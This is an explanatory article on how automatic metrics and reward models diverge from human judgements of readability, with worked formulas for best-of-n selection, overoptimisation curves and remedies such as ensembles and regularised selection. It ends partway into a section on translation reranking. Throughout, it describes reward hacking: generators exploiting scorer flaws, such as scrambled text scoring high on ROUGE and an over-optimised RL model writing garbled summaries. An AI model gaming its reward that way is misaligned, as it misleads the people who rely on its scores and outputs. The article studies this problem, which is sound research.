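# Trade-offs between automatic metric scores and readability in generated text

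## What automatic scores measure and what readers judge

In text generation, a computer program writes natural language, such as a summary, a translation, a picture caption, an essay, a story, or the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The most trusted way to judge such a text is to have people read it, but that is slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) complained in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of their changes every day. They proposed a program as an "automated understudy" for the judges. Programs and models like this, which give a text a numerical score without a human reading it, are called automatic metrics.

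A metric's errors do limited harm when it is used only to evaluate finished systems. They matter more when its scores determine which text readers see, which can happen in three ways. In best-of-n selection, a generator samples n candidate texts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In iterative refinement, a model rewrites a draft over several rounds, each guided by feedback or a score on the previous version. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loop in which a revision system produces a new version and a quality evaluator checks it, until the text meets a stopping condition. In reinforcement learning (RL), training makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely, so the score affects everything the model writes afterwards.

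These procedures differ in how far they can move a text away from what the generator would otherwise write. Selection only picks among texts that the generator already produces, so it can choose a strange text only if one turns up by chance. Revision can move a text away from the first draft step by step. Training changes the generator itself, so a kind of text that was once extremely rare can become its normal output. In all three, the score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the quality they actually want.

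### Counting the words shared with a reference

The simplest metrics still in wide use compare the generated text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU does this for translations, and ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, does it for summaries. Both count n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words.

For ROUGE-1 the items to count are single words, and for ROUGE-2 they are pairs of neighbouring words. Let m be the number of items that the candidate shares with the reference, counting a repeated item no more often than the reference contains it. Let c and r be the total numbers of items in the candidate and in the reference. Then:

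precision P = m / c

recall R = m / r

F = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + r)

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but m is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's original ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were recall scores, but papers now usually report F-scores.

The reference "the storm closed the airport on Monday" has seven words. Candidate A is "the airport shut on Monday because of the storm". Candidate B is the reference with its words scrambled, "Monday the the airport on storm closed".

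| Score | Candidate A | F | Candidate B (scramble) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | m = 6, c = 9, r = 7 | 0.75 | m = 7, c = 7, r = 7 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | m = 3, c = 8, r = 6 | 0.43 | m = 3, c = 6, r = 6 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | m = 4, c = 9, r = 7 | 0.50 | m = 4, c = 7, r = 7 | 0.57 |

All three scores are higher for the scramble. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so any shuffle of the reference gets a perfect score. The other two depend on order, but weakly. The scramble happens to keep three of the reference's word pairs ("the airport", "airport on", "storm closed"), and candidate A also keeps three ("the airport", "on Monday", "the storm"). Candidate A then scores lower because it is longer, using two extra words to say the same thing grammatically. It also gets no credit for "shut", which means the same as "closed".

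BLEU works from precision alone, for sequences of one to four words, and multiplies in a penalty for short output. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the four precisions, and c and r now for the lengths in words of the candidate translations and the references:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to handle two kinds of degenerate output. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of "the" seven times has a plain word precision of 7/7, because every word occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore caps the count of each word at the most that any single reference contains, which lowers the precision to 2/7. It also penalizes candidates that are too short, such as "of the", whose words and word pair all match. Neither safeguard addresses the storm scramble. On that example, a version of BLEU that stops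 at word pairs gives 0.50 for candidate A and 0.71 for candidate B. The full version gives zero for both, because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference.

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" presents BLEU as a score for a whole test corpus, not for single sentences. A zero of this sort is very rare over a whole corpus, and the paper states that the score needs to match human judgement only on average. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference reads "economy of East Asia", but such mismatches affect all systems about equally, so they cancel out in a comparison. In the paper's own test of three commercial translation systems and two human translators, BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human judges did.

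### Scores learned from people's judgements

Word overlap has become less useful as generators have improved. The evaluation survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) observed that the surface features behind older metrics often can no longer distinguish newer models. References are also expensive, and a conversational reply or story continuation may have thousands of good versions that share few words. So developers turned to metrics that draw more directly on human judgement.

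A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict the quality of a text. The best-known family is COMET, for translation. One version, COMET-QE, uses only the source sentence and its translation, without a reference. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, attribute the strength of this approach in translation to a yearly competition between metrics, which keeps producing new human ratings to train on. Where ratings are scarce, some researchers instead train on the scores of an older overlap metric, or label the reference "good" and a copy with words missing "bad". Ito and colleagues warn that these substitutes are likely to differ from real evaluations.

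Reward models learn from choices between texts instead of ratings. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks one. A network then gives each answer a score s, usually on the assumption that

probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only differences between scores carry meaning here. A score of 3 says nothing by itself about whether the text is good, and a developer who uses a reward model to select or train is relying on it to order texts correctly, including texts unlike any that the choosers saw.

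An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts, often with a rubric, which is a written list of what to look for. It doesn't need a set of ratings for the task, and adding a criterion takes only a sentence in the prompt. This flexibility explains much of its popularity. All three kinds of score depend on word order, so the storm scramble should score badly on them, although carefully chosen nonsense can still get high scores from an LLM judge.

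### Readability and coherence

Readability is how easily a reader can follow the sentences of a text, and coherence is how well those sentences fit together into one line of thought. A text can have one without the other. A tightly argued legal opinion may be coherent but very hard to read, while five plain sentences are still easy to read when they are in the wrong order. Formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid, which converts sentence length and word length into a school grade, measure readability in a narrower sense, without involving a reader.

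Researchers have been careless with these terms. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 conference papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, containing 478 human evaluations, each of a single criterion. The papers used 204 names for what were, by the reviewers' count, 71 distinct criteria. "Readability" had ten different meanings, including fluency and usefulness for a task. "Coherence" had eight, one of which combined fluency and grammar. The papers didn't define the criterion in 279 of the evaluations, and in 311 they didn't report the question that judges answered. The count of 71 is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about what a paper had evaluated. Their best agreement score was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which supports their argument that the terms are confused. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and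 Thomson, 2024) offers a partial remedy, the third version of a standard data sheet for recording how a human evaluation was run.

People confuse coherence and clarity even when they have definitions in front of them, so better documentation will not remove all of the confusion. Du and colleagues had annotators label the purpose of edits to Wikipedia articles, news stories and abstracts of scientific papers. Coherence edits were defined as making the text logically linked and consistent as a whole, and clarity edits as making it more concise, readable and understandable. Of 393 edits whose final label was coherence, 312 had at least one of three annotators choose a different label, and in over two thirds of those disagreements the other label was clarity.

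LLM judges have the same weakness. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged each of 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality, and compared a judge's scores before and after. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, though the human annotators agreed that this should affect coherence. Spelling mistakes lowered the same score by 1.16 points, and inserting a fact that contradicted the source lowered it by 2.91. A writer trying to raise that coherence score would have gained far more from correcting spelling than from putting the sentences in order.

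GPT-4, the stronger model, was better at detecting damage relevant to the criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably. Both models are old now, so the exact numbers are out of date.

The tendency has not gone away, however. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a rater's general impression influences every separate mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit, measured halo in 12 LLM judges of student essays. It defined halo, roughly, as the correlation that remains between marks for different traits after accounting for the real link between those traits. The judges averaged 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49, which is well above the human raters with the least halo and about level with those who had the most (0.26). But the audit includes a serious warning about this comparison,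 because halo in the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one way of calibrating the scores and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. The claim that LLM judges show about as much halo as people is therefore tentative.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found a similar result in essays by language learners. When models were asked for a single overall mark, their marks correlated strongly with people's marks for separate aspects, in some cases more strongly than when models were asked about the aspect itself. This is partly because learners who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others. A high correlation with human coherence marks is therefore poor evidence that a model has measured coherence.

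The usual advice is to ask about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. This seems sensible, but it cannot fully prevent the confusion, because Hu and colleagues found it even when prompting for each criterion separately.

### How researchers collect readers' judgements, and how many they need

In most studies, readers rate one text at a time, often from 1 to 5, for overall quality or a named criterion. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations of this kind and 72 that asked readers to compare or rank texts. Ratings are easy to collect but hard to compare across readers, because one reader may give a 4 to a text that another would give a 3.

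In a pairwise comparison, the reader sees two texts and picks the better one. The reader should not know which system wrote which text, and the texts should appear in random order. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, report that comparisons have in some cases produced better agreement between readers. But a preference is relative, so a text can win every comparison and still be bad if the others are worse. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by asking readers to pick only the best and worst texts in a small set.

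Readers' judgments depend on who the readers are as well as on what they are asked. Papineni and colleagues used ten native English speakers, who saw only the English text and judged its readability and fluency, and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could also check it against the Chinese source. Both groups saw translations by two people, one a native English speaker and the other a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. The English group found a clear difference between the two translators, but the Chinese group found no statistically reliable difference, probably because they paid more attention to meaning than to fluency.

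Then there is the number of judgements. Suppose readers really do prefer the texts from one procedure 55% of the time. How many comparisons does it take to tell that from a coin toss? The standard formula for a preference rate p is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level (a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none) and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists). For p = 0.55 this comes to about 780 comparisons. For a 60% preference it is about 195, and for 70% fewer than 50. With 100 comparisons, a study would detect a true 55% preference only about one time in six.

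The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If ten readers each judge 78 pairs, or if the same few prompts are reused, the 780 judgements contain less information than 780 independent ones would. A small study that finds "no significant difference" in readability after optimisation therefore shows very little, unless it was designed to detect only large damage.

### How closely current metrics follow readers

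Readers disagree with each other, which limits how closely any metric can match their judgments. In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B continued each of 50 news and encyclopedia prompts in five ways, and two raters scored the overall quality of the 250 results from 1 to 5. Their agreement was modest, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.324 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

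Garcés Arias then computed two proxies at successive points in every text. The "coherence" proxy measured how predictable the words were, using the average log probability that another language model assigned to them. The "diversity" proxy measured how seldom the text repeated sequences of two to four words. Each text received a score for how closely the course of each proxy resembled its course in human-written texts. The diversity score correlated with the quality ratings at 0.536, and the coherence score at only 0.146, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.285. Garcés Arias lists several possible reasons for the weak coherence result, including the limits of predictability as a proxy for coherence. The raters judged overall quality, so the result does not establish how well the proxy tracks coherence itself. But such a weak correlation gives little reason to expect that optimising the proxy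 would produce better texts.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), drawing on a large comparison from 2025, reports that LLM judges approximate human judgements in some tasks, but that their reliability varies considerably by judge model, dataset and the property being judged. Agreement with people on summaries therefore doesn't establish agreement on short stories, nor does agreement on fluency establish agreement on coherence. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reviews evidence that LLM judges' verdicts shift with factors unrelated to quality, such as which text comes first and how the prompt is framed. Shuffling the order corrects for position bias on average, but not for a bias towards some feature of the writing itself.

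*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested a wide range of the metrics then used for natural language generation (NLG) and found that they reflected human judgements of individual outputs only weakly, yet seemed reliable for comparing whole systems. Learned metrics have since improved on those correlations, but the difference still matters because best-of-n selection, revision and RL use the scores of individual texts, where errors don't average out as they do across a system's many outputs.

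### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In text generation, this problem has a mild version and a severe one.

In the mild version, the metric is only noisy. Suppose that score and true quality are linearly related across ordinary texts, with a correlation of 0.5. A text that scores two standard deviations above average will then be, on average, one standard deviation above average in quality. That is half the gain the score suggests, but choosing by score still gives better texts on average than choosing at random.

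The severe version requires texts outside the ordinary range. Neither newspaper editors nor working summarisers write "Monday the the airport on storm closed", so a collection of real summaries contains nothing like it, and ROUGE's inability to penalise it doesn't affect the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings. But a procedure that searches for high ROUGE isn't limited to texts that anyone would write, so it can produce the scramble and score well. Similarly, Papineni and colleagues' defence of BLEU, that its errors affect all systems equally and cancel out, holds only until somebody tunes one of the systems on BLEU.

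Metric exploitation, called reward hacking in the RL literature, means raising a score through the metric's errors without improving the text, or while making it worse. Overoptimisation is the broader pattern in which true quality first rises with the score, then levels off and falls as optimisation continues. Even a high correlation with human ratings cannot rule out either, because researchers measure it on texts not yet optimised against the metric. Ruling them out takes a direct test in which researchers optimise the score and readers compare the results, blind, with texts the same generator produced before optimisation.

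## Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates

Best-of-n is the simplest of the three procedures because it changes neither the generator nor the texts it writes. The generator samples n candidates for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ, and readers see only the one that scores highest. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used best-of-n as a simple alternative to RL in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It needs no training, but producing each text takes n times as much computation.

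Rescaling the scores doesn't change which candidate is selected as long as the ranking stays the same. As the number of candidates grows, whether the top-ranked one is really the best depends more on how the metric scores unusual texts.

### The arithmetic of selection

A small model shows why selection picks out a metric's errors along with good texts. Let the score S of a draft be its true quality Q plus an error E:

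S = Q + E

Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error, and since the two vary equally, they contribute equally on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal errors, which for means of zero is

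expected quality at score s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. If Mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of n scores averages √2 × Mₙ, and the quality of the candidate with that score averages half of that. The last column of the table shows a separate property, readability, which is assumed to have a correlation of −0.2 with the score.

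| n | Mₙ | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Change in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.50 |

Rises in score and quality are in standard deviations of quality, and changes in readability are in standard deviations of readability. At n = 16 the score rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25, so half of the apparent improvement is error. In this model more candidates always help, but the returns diminish quickly. Generating 100 candidates instead of 16 takes about six times as much computation and adds roughly half a standard deviation of quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound, Mₙ ≤ √(2 log n), which explains why the gains grow slowly.

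If a property and the score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts changes that property by an average of ρ × Mₙ of its standard deviations. Equal variances imply a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality, which is optimistic. The predictability measure that Garcés Arias tested correlated with raters' marks at only 0.146. If that correlation also held among drafts for a single prompt, choosing the best of 16 by predictability would raise rated quality by about 0.26 standard deviations.

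The same rule produces the losses in readability. A correlation of −0.2 between metric score and readability is easy to overlook, since with 100 rated texts it would barely be distinguishable from zero. It could arise if a summary metric's score rises with each fact included, because adding facts tends to make sentences denser. Yet with this correlation, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts lowers the average selected text to about the 36th percentile of readability among ordinary drafts. Readers who judged readability alone, without error, would prefer a random draft to the selected one about 60% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, a study would need about 195 comparisons to detect this preference reliably.

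Readers asked only which text is better overall may well choose the highest-scoring candidate, because its quality has risen by more than its readability has fallen. Their overall preference can therefore hide the loss of readability.

### Large errors and bad texts with high scores

Normally distributed errors cannot make true quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in their experiments and concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or a different problem was involved.

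One possibility is that the metric's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. When errors are normally distributed, a draft with an extreme score nearly always has some real quality too. When errors have heavy tails and quality doesn't, an extreme score most likely comes from one huge error. As the number of candidates n grows, the highest-scoring draft is increasingly likely to be one with a huge error, and its expected quality drifts back towards the average, which is what choosing at random would give. If the errors are independent of quality, its expected quality can't go below that average.

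The winner can be worse than an ordinary draft only if the metric's errors favour bad texts. Suppose, again in the equal-variance model, that one draft in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a higher score than any ordinary draft can reach, and that these drafts are all two standard deviations worse than average.

| n | Chance that a trick appears | Quality of winner, no tricks | Quality of winner, with tricks |
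|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Drafts that trick the metric into a high score hardly matter when choosing among 16 candidates. Among 1,000, one of them gets the top score most of the time, and the average result is worse than picking a draft at random. Ordinary validation would almost certainly miss this problem because only about one random pair of drafts in 500 includes one, so they can lower the metric's agreement with readers by at most 0.2 percentage points.

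Gao and colleagues think something like this mainly caused the decline they saw. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### How far selection can move the output

To compare different values of n, researchers measure how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would normally write, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made a text, averaged over the selected texts.

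For best-of-n the calculation is short. If a draft scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's drafts, selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected texts gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The formula is exact if no two candidates ever tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. A generator that always writes the same sentence, for instance, has a divergence of zero for every n. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.2 at n = 512.

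The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, a limit that doesn't apply to training on the same metric. Best-of-100 can therefore make a text at most 100 times more likely, so nonsense that the generator writes once in a billion drafts will remain extremely rare.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements to measure overoptimisation than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers and checked the results against the gold scores.

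With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score from best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. The researchers chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

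The curve is much gentler when plotted against n than against d. If a reward model's gain peaked at 4 nats (an invented figure), the peak would correspond to n of about 150. At n = 1,000 the selected texts would still have 95% of the peak gain, and at n = 60,000 about two thirds. The gain would not disappear until n reached roughly 24 million. If real metrics behave like this, setting n moderately too high mostly wastes computation. But the curve is an average over many prompts, so some prompts can have very bad results even when the average is good.

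Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator gained less from selection because its texts were better to begin with.

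For RL, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. RL also reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising divergence during RL had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

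Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small reward model's top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which is right. Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Its top answer out of 30,000 defined a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would not rate it higher. The gold score is itself a proxy objective, so the paper's curves show how one reward model diverges from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.

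### What human judges preferred

Stiennon and colleagues had tested selection with human judges two years earlier, using summaries of Reddit posts that were shorter than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on their choices. The researchers then used either ROUGE or one of three reward models to select among as many as 2,048 candidates from a supervised model, one trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labelers compared the selected summaries with those written by the original posters.

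The summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller n, and their peak preference rate among labelers was substantially lower than that of summaries selected by any of the reward models. They also appeared to get worse much faster under further optimisation.

Agreement rates explain part of the gap. On pairs of summaries from this generator, Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with a labeler 57.7% of the time, and the larger reward model 70.8%. Two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. Under the normal model, ROUGE's rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 with a labeler's judgement, and so to a gain of 0.42 standard deviations at n = 16. The reward model's rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 and a gain of 1.07 standard deviations. On summaries from a generator already trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement dropped to about 50%,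 which is chance level. Selecting by ROUGE would therefore probably do little for a generator that is already good.

The reward models had their own blind spots, which the researchers looked for by constructing bad summaries:

- The larger reward model scored the first three sentences of a post above the same sentences in shuffled order only 75.5% of the time. It is more sensitive to order than ROUGE, but it still got a quarter of these cases wrong.
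- It scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time.
- In a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a human-written summary after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end.
- When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

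A best-of-n program would pick up any of these faults that appeared among its candidates.

The researchers also trained a series of generators with RL against an early reward model, each optimised more heavily than the last. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but with further optimisation their preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, an over-optimised generator wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts, on subjects as different as gymnastics and a secretive girlfriend, used many of the same phrases and misspellings.

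That text comes from RL. Selection could not realistically have produced it, because best-of-n would need around 10¹⁰⁹ candidates to reach the model's divergence of about 250 nats. At moderate divergences, the two methods look much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers rated best-of-n and RL summaries similarly when their average reward was the same.

Readability showed little sign of suffering under moderate optimisation. Labelers rated summaries from the main models for "coherence", which their instructions defined as how easy the summary was to read on its own. This is closer to readability as defined here. All the models scored highly, and those trained with human feedback did better than the supervised ones on this and every other criterion. However, the summaries were very short, and labelers rated the outputs of models trained with RL but did not separately rate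 best-of-n outputs.

### Regularised selection

One group of remedies changes the selection rule so that a high score is not enough. Jinnai and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, considered two versions. The obvious one adds the log probability that the generator assigns to each candidate y:

choose the y that maximises r(y) + λ log π(y)

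Here r is the score, π is the generator's probability and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n, and at large λ it returns the candidate with the highest probability under the generator. In most cases, this version did not improve on best-of-n.

A likely reason is that a text's log probability is a poor measure of whether the text is normal. It is a sum over words, so it falls as a text gets longer. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the shorter of two summaries was the more probable one about 72% of the time. Language models also often give repetition a high probability, so this correction may miss a fault like the doubled title.

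The second version replaces log probability with the candidate's average similarity u to the other candidates:

choose the y that maximises r(y) + λ × (1/n) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

A strange draft resembles few of the others, so it needs a much higher score to be chosen. The similarity term comes from minimum Bayes risk selection, an older method common in translation. Jinnai and colleagues show that the term corresponds to a measure of distance from the generator's usual output. It can protect readability only if that usual output is readable, because it favours whatever most drafts have in common.

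Soft best-of-n instead draws the winner at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

Selection almost always picks the top-scoring candidate when τ is small and is nearly random when τ is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this method with one that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. In a toy problem where the true reward was known, tuning located the exact point at which further optimisation began to do harm. With real texts, researchers have to estimate that point by having readers judge selected texts.

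### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy scores every candidate with several reward models. The simplest rule averages the k scores. More cautious rules take the lowest of them, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

r(y) = mean of r₁(y), …, rₖ(y) − λ × variance of r₁(y), …, rₖ(y)

When an ensemble of reward models scores the candidates, a trick that fools one model and not the others loses most of its advantage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. The finding of the Eisenstein paper, given in its title, is that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

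The arithmetic of averaging shows why the problem would remain. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the average has variance

c + (1 − c)/k

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 of a single model's. In the earlier calculation, this would raise the quality gain at n = 16 from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of each error is shared, so that c = 0.5, five models raise the gain only to 1.40, and an unlimited number would raise it to 1.44. Reward models that start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If all of them overvalue length, they will all give the longest draft the highest score, and a penalty for disagreement will do nothing.

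### Limiting n

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-n made the results worse once n, the number of candidates, went above 16. Gao and colleagues, whose labels had no noise, could use much larger values of n, so no single limit is safe in every case.

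Aouad and colleagues relate the limit to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the reward model has learned from M comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed. The average gain is then at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible texts that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If K is the smaller, generating more candidates may help. Once K exceeds the other term, further selection has no information left to use and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to pM. This doesn't give a developer a number to use, since p is an abstraction that nobody has measured for real prompts.

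The experiments test how the best achievable gain depends on M. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and the experiments could not distinguish between the two, but M and √M fitted much worse. The pattern was similar when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels.

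More data therefore improves results slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 11%. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model as the final judge. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### When best-of-n is optimal

Two recent theoretical papers disagree about whether any selection rule is better than best-of-n, mostly because they define success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by the average true reward of the selected text. They show that best-of-n is not optimal in general if we assume only that the reward model's squared error is small on the generator's ordinary output. When n is large, it tends to select texts that the reward model overrates. Their alternative penalises departures from the generator using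 the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in a text's probability more heavily than KL does. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its score. When the reward is either right or wrong, as for a mathematical answer, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average reward is the wrong target for most writing. Nobody observes a true numerical reward for an essay or a conversation, only which of two texts people prefer. So they measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected text beats an ordinary draft, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges a pair of ordinary drafts. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal, and the χ² method can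 be arbitrarily worse. This fits their report that, in practice, tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method in quality or in the number of samples needed.

Their result does not remove the danger of a large n, because a scorer can have low error on ordinary pairs and still give high scores to rare texts that exploit its flaws. They therefore propose a variant with a penalty that applies when selection makes a text more than a chosen number of times as likely as it is under the generator. They prove that, with the penalty properly tuned, this variant is also optimal and does not get worse as n grows.

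Win rate is the more realistic measure, but it counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, which is a drawback for readability. A procedure that produces slightly better text nine times out of ten and gibberish the tenth time has a win rate of 90%, but a reader who gets the gibberish may well conclude that the system is broken. Average reward, if someone could measure it, would reflect how bad the gibberish is.

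## Choosing translations with a learned metric

Translation is a hard test of selecting text by metric score because most readers can't check the output against the original. They will notice a clumsy sentence, but not a wrong date in a smooth one. Researchers therefore hire professional translators to compare the selected text with its source and judge both its readability and its accuracy.

The usual alternative to sampling many candidates is beam search. It builds a translation word by word, keeping only the few most probable partial translations at each step, so its output tends to have a very high probability under the translation model. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, argue that high probability is a poor guide to quality. In one German sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning roughly that everyone could see it coming.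 Beam search translated this literally as "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the model gave both versions far lower probabilities.

### Scoring candidates alone or against each other

Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is best-of-n with a reference-free metric such as COMET-QE, which scores each candidate on its own against the source sentence.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that does need a reference. Nobody has yet written a human translation of a new sentence, so each candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference for the others. With u(y, yⱼ) for the metric's score of candidate y when yⱼ is the reference, the rule is

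choose the y that maximises (1/n) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

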